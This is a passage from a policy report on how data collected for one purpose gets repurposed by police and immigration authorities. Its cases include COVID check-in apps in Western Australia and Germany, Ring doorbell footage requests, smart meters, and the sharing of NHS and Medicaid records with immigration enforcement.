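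By the end of May 2021, the police had tried seven times to get SafeWA data, while investigating crimes that included a stabbing and an assault in which someone's lip was cut. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that justices of the peace issued the orders and that the health department complied with three. Those three covered more than 2,400 people. It isn't known whether the data helped, because Martin's killer pleaded guilty and no court examined the data.

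All this was lawful. SafeWA's privacy policy allowed for disclosures that the law required, so it was more accurate than the premier's assurances. The department's head warned the police commissioner in March 2021 that using the data could damage public confidence, and the government asked the police to stop, but they declined. According to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*, McGowan told parliament that the commissioner considered access to any information lawful unless a law expressly forbade it.

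The government introduced a bill on 15 June, and parliament passed it two days later. The law barred the use of check-in data in general criminal investigations, with up to three years in prison for a breach. It also covered data the state had collected since December, which defeated pending police orders. Morris and Bunn point out that a law this short and quick to pass could have existed from the start. The directions behind the system had never gone before parliament, where someone might have asked about police access to the data.

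An outsider, the state's Auditor General, learned of the police orders before the public did. The Auditor General began a routine audit of the app in March and asked who had access to its data, and the health department disclosed the orders. The audit also found that the department did not check its access logs for misuse. McGowan told parliament in June that the police had used the data twice, while the auditor counted three times.

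### Mainz: an express ban and two cooperating authorities

Germany already had the kind of law that Western Australia lacked. From November 2020, its Infection Protection Act allowed contact details collected from restaurant guests to be used only for tracing infections. Luca, the country's most popular check-in app, also had a technical barrier. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the venue and the local health office both had to agree before anyone could decrypt a guest list.

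In late November 2021, a man fatally injured his head in a fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, the police asked the health office for the restaurant's Luca list, with the prosecutors' agreement. The office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to unlock the list (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). Because control of the data was split between two parties, either could have protected the guests by refusing, but neither did.

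Early reports put the number of people at 21, as did the state's data protection authority when it opened proceedings. But the authority's annual report, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), states that the Luca list named 48 people and that the police had separately copied 21 paper forms. The authority found both uses unlawful and lodged a formal objection with the justice ministry.

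In January 2022, the agencies involved had admitted that prosecutors' access to the Luca app's contact data was not allowed, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). By March, the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the file and concluded that the access was lawful. The justice minister reported this to a parliamentary committee in *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022), along with other cases in which investigators had used paper contact lists. The office approved the use of the lists in three cases, two of attempted manslaughter and one of gang theft, after weighing the seriousness of the crime against the guests' privacy. It rejected the use of a form to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress, and prosecutors dropped that case.

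The ban contained no exception for serious crime, but prosecutors in Rhineland-Palatinate read one into it and kept that view after the regulator objected. Singapore's parliament had at least debated which crimes should qualify, whereas in Rhineland-Palatinate the prosecutors who wanted the data decided this themselves.

### Israel and Henan: when the state already has the data

Israel reversed the sequence by giving a security tool a health purpose. In 2020 the government traced infections with the counterterrorism surveillance system of the Israel Security Agency, known as Shin Bet, as Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Will Watch the Watchmen* (2020) describes. The system tracked mobile phones without requiring people to install an app or consent. Because of its errors, many people received wrong instructions to isolate at home.

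In March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could use the system only under clear criteria, and only for patients who refused to say where they had been or whom they had met, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). That November ministers revived the tracking to deal with a new variant. ACRI (2021), the civil rights group that had brought the case, called the decision illegal, and the government ended the measure within days.

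The ruling covered Shin Bet's health tracing but not its security work. In May 2021, during clashes at the Al Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the agency used phone tracking to find people it believed were involved and sent hundreds of Palestinians a text message threatening to hold them accountable. The Independent reports that the agency admitted flaws in how it sent the messages but defended the tool as proportionate. The Times of Israel's *Attorney general defends use of surveillance tech against Palestinian protesters* identifies it as the same technology the agency had used for contact tracing. Shin Bet had the technology before the pandemic, so this was not a case of health data leaking to a security service, and the court could end the health use without reducing the agency's capabilities.

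Officials in China misused a health system without needing to read anyone's records. Residents carried a health code on their phones, and a red code barred them from public transport and most buildings. After several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' savings, depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June 2022 to protest. Their codes turned red, although many had tested negative. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials for it.

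This expansion happened at the action stage, one of the six stages of a monitoring system. A rule about who may see health data would not have prevented it, because the officials only had to change the colour of a code. The punishments came after a public outcry, and by then the codes had already kept people from moving around the city.

### Systems that stayed within their purpose

Australia's federal app, COVIDSafe, used the same basic design as TraceTogether, so a government server could identify a user's contacts. It differed mainly in its legal protections. When the app launched in April 2020, the health minister issued a determination that limited the data to contact tracing and overrode every other Australian law, including police powers. In mid-May, Parliament replaced the determination with an act that made misuse a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Western Australia's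 officials had seen these protections in operation, since the state signed an agreement on handling COVIDSafe data in August. Less than four months later, the state launched SafeWA without any comparable protection.

The federal law did not fully prevent other agencies from obtaining the data. In late 2020 the official who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that some of them had collected COVIDSafe data incidentally while intercepting other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. An agency that intercepts communications in bulk will also collect data it isn't looking for, and the ban on using the app's data became relevant only after the data had been collected.

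Norway's first app, Smittestopp, collected both Bluetooth contacts and GPS locations and stored them centrally. The data was used for contact tracing and for research into how people moved around, and users could not agree to one without the other. In June 2020, two months after the launch, the data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the processing. It argued that the intrusion was disproportionate because few people were infected and too few used the app for it to work well. The public health institute objected, but it stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. A replacement app, released that December, used the Apple and Google system.

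The Norwegian authority examined whether the collection was justified without waiting for evidence of misuse, and it had the power to stop it. The German regulator acted only after the police had contacted the restaurant's guests, when it could do little more than object.

Decentralised apps that used exposure notification were supposed to keep contact data on the phone and unreadable to others, but this also depended on the rest of the phone's software. In 2021 the privacy research firm AppCensus found that Android phones were writing the Bluetooth codes they sent and received into a system log. Software preinstalled by phone makers and network operators could read that log, and some of it could also identify the phone's owner. A company with logs from many phones could have worked out who had met whom. Google issued a fix, and no one is known to have used the logs this way.

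### Design, law, or data the police did not want

The best-documented police uses mostly involved lists of people at a venue. Luca's operator said in a statement reported by DW that it often received police requests and routinely refused them. Investigators in Rhineland-Palatinate also used paper forms, so the technology did not create the demand for these lists. Police requested TraceTogether's proximity data only once. A log of nearby phones helps police only if they already have a particular person in mind and that person ran the app. This probably explains much of why centralised proximity apps caused so little trouble, so COVIDSafe's clean record is weak evidence that its law worked.

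Usefulness alone does not explain when police accessed the data, however. SafeWA's lists were as useful to detectives after June 2021 as before, but the new law ended police access to them. Singapore's restrictions also covered SafeEntry, the national check-in system, which held the kind of data that police elsewhere wanted. The Singapore police did not access any contact tracing data for investigations between February and August 2021, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs (2021).

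The laws of Western Australia, Singapore and Australia's federal government expressly overrode other legislation and made individual officials liable to prison. New Zealand's government also proposed to make any other use of tracing records an offence, after a campaign by the researcher Andrew Chen that Koi Tū describes. The ban that applied in Mainz, Germany, was just as clear, but the known consequence of breaking it was a regulator's objection to a ministry. Personal liability may well have made the difference, though one German case is not enough to prove it.

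Decentralised apps held no comparable data for the police to request. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) notes that investigators could not have misused the Apple and Google system as they misused Luca, because it does not record locations. Germany's own exposure notification app, the Corona-Warn-App, ran alongside Luca under the same police and law. Because the protection came from not recording locations, it did not depend on how officials behaved afterwards. Anyone who reviews AI conversations faces a similar choice about whether to store readable text at all.

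But no police force is known to have seriously tried to get contact data out of a decentralised app, so the case that these apps resist police rests largely on reasoning from their design. Governments did ask Apple to relax its Bluetooth restrictions for centralised apps. Apple did not do so for Singapore or for France, which made its request publicly, but the restrictions depended on Apple, which could have lifted them with a software update.

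The health benefits also varied. Singapore credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average contact tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. When Australia closed COVIDSafe in August 2022, its health minister said the app had found only two infected people whom manual tracers had missed. According to a document from Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, the city's health offices gave up comprehensive tracing when infections rose too high, recommended the Corona-Warn-App instead, and managed targeted tracing without Luca's software. A centralised list can be worth its risks if it speeds up tracing as much as Singapore reported, but officials in several places accepted those risks for little benefit.

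### What remained after the apps closed

Phones using exposure notification deleted received codes after 14 days, which left little data to delete later. Rhineland-Palatinate stopped requiring restaurants to record guests in February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca. The justice minister argued that this made further action unnecessary, so the disagreement between the prosecutors and the regulator remained unresolved.

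In Western Australia, the 28-day limit on check-ins did not cover those related to an infected person, which the health department could keep indefinitely. It fed these into a larger tracing database, PHOCUS, which combined them with information from other sources. The department also used public transport cards, border passes and security camera footage for contact tracing. The state's Office of the Auditor General found that the department stored the personal and medical information in PHOCUS indefinitely, did not adequately monitor who looked at it, and had told the public little about it. By 2023 Morris and Bunn could no longer find SafeWA's privacy policy on the department's website.

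Singapore's 2021 law required the government to delete the data once a minister decided that the systems were no longer needed. The minister set that date as 5 January 2024, almost three years after the law passed. By 1 February the government had deleted the data and dismantled the servers, according to the Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The one exception was the TraceTogether data from the 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, although Tan had told parliament that the request produced nothing useful.

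## Smart-home devices: when companies pass recordings to the police

Police usually had to get contact tracing records from a health agency, but private companies normally hold the recordings from video doorbells and voice assistants. American law sometimes lets a company decide whether to share these recordings with the police. A company can also introduce, drop, and bring back a tool that helps police request recordings, without a vote or a court ruling.

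Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, has done all three. Its doorbells and security cameras film whoever comes to the door and often the street behind them. About 10 million Americans have a Ring doorbell, according to Krishnamoorthi (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to the company about its practices. Ring stores videos only for customers who pay for a subscription.

### Four ways a recording leaves the home

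| Route | Legal threshold in the United States | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Probable cause to believe the recording is evidence of a crime | A judge |
| Emergency disclosure | A good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait | The company |
| Request to the owner | The owner's voluntary consent | The owner |
| Purchase from a commercial holder | None, on the government's reading of the law | The agency and the seller |

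Police can also send a subpoena, a written demand that judges usually don't review in substance, according to Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021). Ring answers subpoenas with account details such as names, addresses and billing records, but its rules require a warrant for video. It normally tells the owner before it complies. Legal demands to Ring rose by 65% in 2021, and more than 85% of them were search warrants, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Police also sent 2,774 requests that year to preserve an account for up to six months. A preservation request doesn't give police any data by itself, but it keeps the data from being deleted while they look for grounds for a warrant.

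The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what companies like Ring may give the police. An exception for emergencies allows a company to disclose recordings but doesn't require it to. An officer fills in a form, and Ring decides from the form and the officer's account whether the danger is imminent. Nobody outside the company reviews the decision first, and the owner usually hears about it afterwards.

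Amazon (2022) told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that Ring had given police videos this way 11 times between January and the start of July that year. That is very few for a company with millions of cameras, and there is no sign that the emergencies were invented. But Amazon didn't describe the cases, so outsiders can't judge how strictly it applied the standard.

Companies set different policies under the same law. Tom's Guide's *Ring and Nest let police view your video doorbell without your permission* reports that Google's Nest had the same policy as Ring, while Arlo and Wyze required a warrant or court order. Apple and Eufy said they could not hand over footage because they used end-to-end encryption, where only the customer's devices hold the keys. Eufy's maker admitted in early 2023 that some of its video streams had lacked that encryption, so a company's description of its design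 is not always reliable.

### How Ring dropped police requests and restored them

In Ring's early police portal, an officer could mark an area on a map and generate an email asking every Ring user inside it for footage. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that if a user refused, the police could still seek the footage from Amazon with a warrant. In 2021 Ring replaced the private emails with public posts on Neighbors, its neighbourhood app, so residents could see what the police were asking for. By July 2022, 2,161 police agencies had joined, and Consumer Reports counted more than 2,500 in April 2023.

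Ring switched to public posts as a result of a two-year audit by the Policing Project at New York University. According to Amazon, the auditors found that the posts did not enable the continuous bulk surveillance that worried them most, and that most requests concerned fairly serious crimes such as burglaries and shootings. Markey asked whether Ring would permanently bar immigration enforcement and other federal agencies from requesting recordings. Amazon replied that Ring stood by its existing commitments, but it did not promise that they were permanent.

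Ring ended the request tool in January 2024, in an announcement that was mostly about new ways to share funny and heartwarming clips. Police could still post safety advice and news, but they could no longer ask for or receive video through the app (Kuhn, 2024, *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post*).

Fifteen months later, Ring's founder announced that police requests would return through a partnership with Axon, which sells body cameras and evidence software to the police (Siminoff, 2025, *Ring announces plans to work with Axon to bring Community Request service*). Ring launched the service that September as Community Requests (Ring, 2025). An investigator draws a boundary around the scene, sets a time window and enters a case number. Ring then posts the request publicly and notifies camera owners in the area. They can share clips or ignore the request,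 and the police can't see who ignored it.

The restored tool has real limits, and requests are as public as they were before 2024. But an owner who shares a clip consents on behalf of everyone else in it. Ring also automatically sends the investigator the owner's home address and account email, according to Ring's *Community Request*. The video then goes into Axon's evidence system, where Ring's privacy rules no longer apply.

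Ring's 2024 decision was a company policy that a later policy was enough to undo, whereas the census director J.C. Capt needed an act of Congress to get around a promise of confidentiality.

### Search Party and Flock

In October 2025 Ring launched Search Party, a feature for finding lost dogs. The dog's owner posts a picture, and software checks recordings from nearby outdoor cameras for a match. If it finds one, it alerts the camera's owner, who can choose whether to share the clip. Ring turned the feature on by default for cameras that save video to its servers, and Krishnamoorthi counted six steps to turn it off.

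In the same month, Ring (2025) announced that police forces using software from Flock Safety would also be able to send Community Requests. Flock's cameras log the licence plate, time and location of passing cars and alert the police when a plate is on a "hot list" (Fortune, 2026). Police can also search the records across state lines. Krishnamoorthi cites a case in which Texas authorities searched Flock's network of 83,000 cameras, including some in states that protect access to abortion, for a woman who had had an abortion. The county sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

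The two announcements became one controversy in February 2026, when Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl. Many viewers saw a network that could look for people as easily as for dogs. Four days after the game, Ring (2026) cancelled the Flock arrangement, saying it would have taken more time and resources than expected. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) notes that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. The backlash seems to have ended a partnership through which no video had ever been shared. Search Party, which had caused the backlash, was still on by default when Krishnamoorthi complained two weeks later.

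The viewers' suspicion had some basis. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* quotes a message Siminoff sent to all staff soon after the launch, describing the feature as "first for finding dogs". TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* published a longer extract, in which he called the feature a foundation and looked forward to being able to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring denied that this meant mass surveillance.

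The email concerns the future rather than an existing product, and as Ring describes it, Search Party sends nothing to the police. But Search Party does establish that Ring may search customers' recordings on someone else's behalf unless those customers object. A search for a person would need different recognition software, but the cameras, stored video and default setting would already be in place. Ring has since added face recognition in a separate feature called Familiar Faces. Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, reports on a class action over that feature's ability to store the facial data of anyone who walks into view. The visitors in that lawsuit had no settings to change because the camera belonged to someone else.

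Some cities suspended or ended their contracts with Flock, and in August the company introduced new controls for auditing police searches, according to Duffy (2026), in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. Audits can expose an officer who looks up a former partner, but they are less useful against a search that the officer's own department approves of, which was the problem in Texas.

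### Whether the recordings solve crimes

Police have understandable reasons for wanting access to recordings. Officers have always knocked on doors after a crime to ask what people saw, and a camera records events more reliably than a neighbour remembers them. Asking everyone on a street at once is quicker than going door to door, which matters when videos may be deleted or a suspect is still at large. When Ring closed its first request tool, police officials in Santa Monica, California, expected some effect on investigations (Casuso, 2024, *Ring Discontinues App Police Use to Request Video Footage*).

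Ring's best example is the shooting near Brown University in December 2025. The police in Providence, Rhode Island, issued a Community Request, and within hours seven residents had shared 168 videos. According to Ring, one of the videos revealed a new witness, who helped the police identify the suspect's car and solve the case. The account is the company's own, but it is hard to dismiss because it specifies how the video led to the witness and then to the car.

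It is harder to find out how often this happens. When NBC News asked 40 police departments with Ring partnerships in 2020, 13 said the footage had led to no arrests, 13 confirmed some, and most of the others didn't know. Even an arrest count would not show whether the police would have found the suspect without the footage. A useful study would compare similar crimes in places with and without the request tool, and Ring's withdrawal of the tool in 2024 would have been a good opportunity for one.

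The Brown case is also a good argument for only one of the four routes, letting the police ask, because the residents chose to help. It provides little evidence about disclosure without the owner's consent. The argument for emergency disclosure is that a kidnapped child may not survive the wait for a judge. That is a serious point, although judges can approve warrants by phone, and Arlo and Wyze evidently thought they could manage without the exception.

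### What an electricity meter reveals

Even a device without a camera or microphone can record life at home. Old electricity meters gave the supplier one total a month. The smart meters that Naperville, Illinois, installed in residents' homes took a reading every 15 minutes, or nearly 3,000 a month, and the city's utility kept the readings for up to three years. A jump in usage at 6:30 a.m. suggests that someone got up then, and two weeks of flat usage in August suggest an empty house. Appliances also draw power in recognisable patterns, so an analyst can often work out which ones are running.

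A group of residents sued, and in 2018 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches by the government. The city had argued that customers gave up their privacy by sharing the data with the utility. The court disagreed, reasoning that people hardly volunteer for monitoring by having electricity at home.

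The court allowed the collection anyway because it considered the search reasonable. The utility wanted the data to run and modernise the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and city policy required a warrant or court order before the police could see it. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get.

The collection is therefore lawful partly because of its purpose. If Naperville began routinely passing readings to detectives, it would weaken its own legal basis for collecting them. The companies that sell smart doorbells and speakers don't face this risk, because the Fourth Amendment restrains governments, and only the Naperville utility belonged to one.

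### A voice assistant in a murder case

In November 2015, Victor Collins was found dead in a hot tub at the home of James Bates in Bentonville, Arkansas. Bates owned an Amazon Echo, a speaker that sends a recording to Amazon when it detects its wake word. The police got a warrant for any recordings from it. Amazon handed over account details but challenged the demand for the recordings, arguing that people's questions to a voice assistant and its answers are protected speech, so the state should have to show an unusually strong need for them.

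No judge ruled on this argument. Bates, who had pleaded not guilty, agreed to the release in March 2017, and prosecutors dropped the murder charge later that year. The prosecution relied more on a smart water meter than on the speaker, though the case is often remembered for the speaker. The meter had logged about 140 gallons of use in the early hours, which investigators took as a sign that someone had hosed down the patio. The defence disputed the reading.

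Amazon's resistance shows that a company can delay a demand even after a judge has approved it. But Amazon chose to resist, much as William Lane Austin did at the Census Bureau, and another company could have complied immediately.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

Agencies can buy data without a warrant or the owner's consent. The Supreme Court requires a warrant before the government can force a phone company to hand over location records, but agencies take the position that this rule covers only compulsion. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes purchases made on that theory: US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app, and several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day.

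The Stored Communications Act would probably prevent Ring from selling its customers' videos to the police, but it generally does not cover data brokers, which buy records from apps and resell them. The risk for smart homes is therefore greatest when a device's app passes household information to advertisers or brokers, who may not be bound by the restrictions on the original company.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by stopping federal agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills are still pending. A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of commercial datasets that are "sensitive", but each agency decides which of its datasets qualify.

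### Recordings that nobody had time to watch

Strangers used to leave most home recordings unwatched because there was too much footage for people to review. Suppose that each of 10 million doorbells records twenty one-minute clips a day. Watching the resulting three million-plus hours of video would take over 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Detectives therefore asked for footage from a particular street and hour. This limit protected privacy although nobody had designed it to, as did the incompatible software that delayed Europe's DNA network.

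AI analysis removes much of the work of linking and sorting data. Just Security explains that older systems joined datasets through shared identifiers, such as names or phone numbers, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. Large language models can work directly on reports, transcripts and posts. They can also identify people from what they said and how they said it. In recent studies, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

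Transcripts from a voice assistant are already searchable text. Video must first be described in text. Ring's software, sold to customers as a convenience, writes descriptions of clips and lets owners search them, for example to find out when a parcel arrived. An investigator with the same tool and many people's recordings could search for everyone who visited a particular house, or for visitors who wore a headscarf.

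An analyst can then start with a characteristic and search for everyone who has it, instead of starting with a suspect and looking for recordings. Just Security's examples are political, such as asking who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest against immigration enforcement. Its argument concerns military and intelligence agencies, and it does not document any of them running such a query. But the ability is well established, and someone could use it without any change to the data collection. Swedish phone metadata similarly became more revealing while the mandate stayed the same.

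Language models that make recordings easier to analyze also make mistakes easier to produce. One study that Just Security cites found that five language models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst may reasonably expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one, so the people in the recordings are likely to bear the consequences of errors.

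### A key that Ring deletes after a day

In his 2022 letter, Markey had also asked Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default. Amazon declined because some features would stop working, and kept it as an option. In August 2026 Ring announced a compromise, which its *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes. Each camera's video is encrypted with keys that change every five minutes. Ring's copies of the keys stay in a secure enclave, an isolated part of its servers that even its own operators can't log in to. For 24 hours the enclave can release keys to software that runs features the customer has switched on, such as video search. Ring then irreversibly overwrites its copies and keeps no backup, but the owner's devices keep their copies of the keys.

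Amazon began introducing Ring's new encryption system in phases in September and plans to make it the default for all customers. Ring says that when a customer has the new encryption, the company can give the police account information and encrypted video files, but not video they can watch, according to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026). That limit should apply to emergency disclosures as well as warrants. Even Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urges people to switch off their Ring cameras, calls the change a big improvement, though it still objects to the face recognition and the partnership with Axon.

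The design is weakest during the first day, when Ring still has the keys and police who move quickly could ask a court to make Ring use them. The enclave releases keys only to approved software, but Ring decides which software to approve. The design also leaves AI analysis in place, since its purpose is to let Ring's software keep examining new video. If written descriptions of the clips outlast the keys, an investigator could learn from them much of what the video would have shown.

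Encryption also does not limit what the cameras record. In November 2026 Ring announced a small drone that films inside the home while flying preset paths. Guariglia and Budington (2026) oppose it on principle in *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*. Once Ring no longer holds the encryption keys, police who want such footage will have to ask the owner or get a warrant for the owner's devices. The owner will then usually know about the search, which was not guaranteed when police could go to Amazon.

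## Health records: when government databases are linked

Governments often hold health records themselves, so one agency can get them from another without involving the patient, whereas police who want a doorbell recording have to deal with a company or a homeowner. Immigration authorities in England and the United States have used health databases this way to find people, and they mainly wanted addresses, not medical histories.

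### How a birth date leads to an address

Linking a health database to another agency's records can reveal where someone lives. Suppose an immigration agency is looking for a man who overstayed his visa and has left his last known address. The agency sends his name and date of birth to the health service, which searches for a patient with the same details. If it finds one, it sends back the address it uses for his appointment letters. The two databases need only a few details in common for the agency to learn whatever else the health service is willing to send.

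Health service records are useful for locating people because patients have a strong reason to keep their addresses up to date. Someone avoiding the authorities may never register a car or a business but will still want to receive test results.

A match can also be wrong. If 5,000 men share a common name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 20,000 days, more than a fifth will share a birth date with at least one other. An officer relying on name and birth date could go to the wrong home. Matching on an identity number prevents most of these mistakes, but it also makes people much easier to find through the linked databases.

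Fortune (2026), citing reporting by 404 Media, describes ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir provides to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tool uses data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to map people ICE may want to deport. It also gives each person's address a "confidence score" estimating how likely they are to live there now.

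An address in a health record can tell an officer where to find a patient, which a diagnosis of diabetes can't. The occupiers of the Netherlands used its population registers to locate people. Officials, however, tend to rank health data by how much it would embarrass the patient if it became public, with diagnoses at the top and addresses near the bottom. That ranking makes sense for a data breach, but it understates the risk of giving officers access to addresses. Addresses also tend to have weaker legal protection than medical details, and a request for them sounds modest.

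### Patients' addresses in England

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, was getting patients' addresses from the National Health Service (NHS) before any published agreement covered the practice. In the first eleven months of 2016 it sent 8,127 requests to NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data systems in England, and these helped it trace 5,854 people. The two bodies published a memorandum of understanding late that year, which took effect on 1 January 2017. *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing between NHS Digital and the Home Office*, a report by parliament's Health and Social Care Committee, notes that the agreement formalized existing ad hoc arrangements. The Danish parliament had similarly approved the use of DNA in burglary cases after the police had made it routine.

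The agreement covered administrative details and excluded medical information. It relied on a power to disclose data for criminal investigations, which applied because overstaying a visa is a crime in Britain.

In January 2018 the committee heard from health professionals and migrant groups. *NHS Digital must immediately stop sharing patients' addresses with the Home Office*, a politics.co.uk report, mentions their account of a woman who died after being too afraid to see a doctor about a persistent cough. The committee's chair then asked NHS Digital to withdraw from the agreement. UK Parliament's *Stop sharing confidential patient information for immigration enforcement purposes* (2018) gives the chair's reasons, including inadequate consultation and a failure to consider the effects on public health.

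Ministers refused in February. They argued that people using a taxpayer-funded service could not reasonably expect the government to keep their non-medical data from other officials with lawful powers, and said such data was at the "lower end of the privacy spectrum". The committee replied in April that patients' addresses should remain confidential because, according to Wired-Gov's *NHS Digital failing to uphold patient interest* (2018), patients give doctors their addresses in the same good faith as the rest of their information. It also criticised NHS Digital's leaders for lacking independence from the government.

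Pulse's *GP patient data 'inappropriately' shared with immigration officers, MPs find* reports that immigration officers also went directly to a family doctor's practice and asked it to confirm a patient's address. Doctors' leaders complained that the Home Office was treating patient data "like the Yellow Pages", a telephone directory.

The government gave way on 9 May 2018. Sarah Wollaston, the Conservative who chaired the committee, had proposed an amendment to a data protection bill that would have restricted the sharing. During the debate, a minister announced that the Home Office would stop using health records to find people who had only overstayed or entered illegally, though it could still ask about people facing deportation over serious crimes. The government formally ended the agreement that November.

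Ministers had rejected the same arguments from the committee in February, but the political situation had since changed. In April the Windrush scandal revealed that the Home Office had treated long-settled residents, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants, and the home secretary resigned. The government also risked losing a vote on the amendment. It's hard to tell whether the scandal or the vote mattered more, but NHS Digital, which was responsible for the data, had been willing to keep sharing it. Under a separate arrangement that survived, hospitals report overseas patients with unpaid bills of £500 or more to the Home Office, which can refuse them visas.

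### Medicaid and the promise to applicants

Medicaid is much larger, with about 79 million people enrolled, according to *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026). The states run it with a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). LAist's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports that for decades officials told applicants that the government would not use their names, addresses or immigration status for immigration enforcement. ICE also had a published policy against such use from at least 2013.

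On 10 June 2025, federal health department officials told the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) to transfer Medicaid enrollees' data to the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. The Network for Public Health Law's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Announces Policy of Sharing Medicaid Data* (2025) recounts that CMS sent data from California, Illinois and Washington state three days later. A formal agreement in July gave Homeland Security daily access, according to HIPAA Journal. The administration didn't publicly announce the policy until a court had intervened.

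A group of states led by California sued on 1 July in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for them in August in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). ICE seemed mainly to want the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully, but CMS appeared to have given it "unfettered access" to all information about every patient, including citizens.

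Chhabria barred the federal agencies from using Medicaid data from the 20 states then in the case until they had gone through a proper decision process. He said agencies must give reasons when they change a policy, especially one that people have relied on, and these agencies seemed to have considered neither the damage to Medicaid nor a narrower request. He did not find that sharing the data with ICE was illegal in itself. In a footnote, he doubted whether CMS could have kept its old promise if Homeland Security had objected.

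The agencies took just over three months. On 21 November the government filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Completion of Decisionmaking Process by Defendants* (2025), with documents explaining the new policy. Four days later CMS (2025) published an official notice of the policy, which described the data's original purposes as running and overseeing Medicaid and protecting its integrity.

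On 29 December, in a second order, Chhabria allowed most of what ICE had asked for. An immigration statute requires federal records on the "identity and location of aliens" to be available to Homeland Security on request. He read this as binding CMS, despite its officials' promises. Singapore's ministers had similarly overlooked a general law when they made their promises about TraceTogether.

The states pointed to several privacy laws, but each had exceptions or limits. The rules under HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, allow disclosure for law enforcement. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. The Social Security Act allows disclosures authorized by other federal laws. The states also argued that patients had relied on the old promise, but ICE had considered this and given it "little to no weight" for people in the country unlawfully. Chhabria called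 the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces", but the law required only adequate reasoning.

The ruling still set limits for the states in the lawsuit, by then 22. CMS could share data only about people not lawfully residing in the country, and only their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. It could not share even those details if it could not separate them from other people's information. Chhabria blocked the sharing of anything else because the new policy was too vague and did not even make clear whether ICE could get sensitive medical information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Homeland Security nonetheless called the ruling a victory for the rule of law and taxpayers.

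### A limit that the database could not apply

The limit depended on knowing who was in the country unlawfully, and Medicaid's records may not show this. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, warns that nobody can identify these people in the data if CMS has roughly the same data as outside researchers. Most of them can't enrol in full Medicaid, though hospitals can claim Medicaid payment for treating them in emergencies. A non-citizen in the database could be a student, a refugee or a permanent resident.

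On 7 January 2026, nine days after the ruling, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. The State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes what government lawyers then told the states. In February they wrote that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the unclear cases and had not yet loaded the data into any system its officers used. In March they offered to filter the file for people with final deportation orders. The states replied that if the file needed filtering, it must include people whose data CMS should never have sent. CMS had selected everyone its database listed as a non-citizen.

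*Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data. Chhabria ordered a pause in late May, after officials admitted that CMS had sent more than he had allowed. A separate file on refugees in Minnesota had included US citizens.

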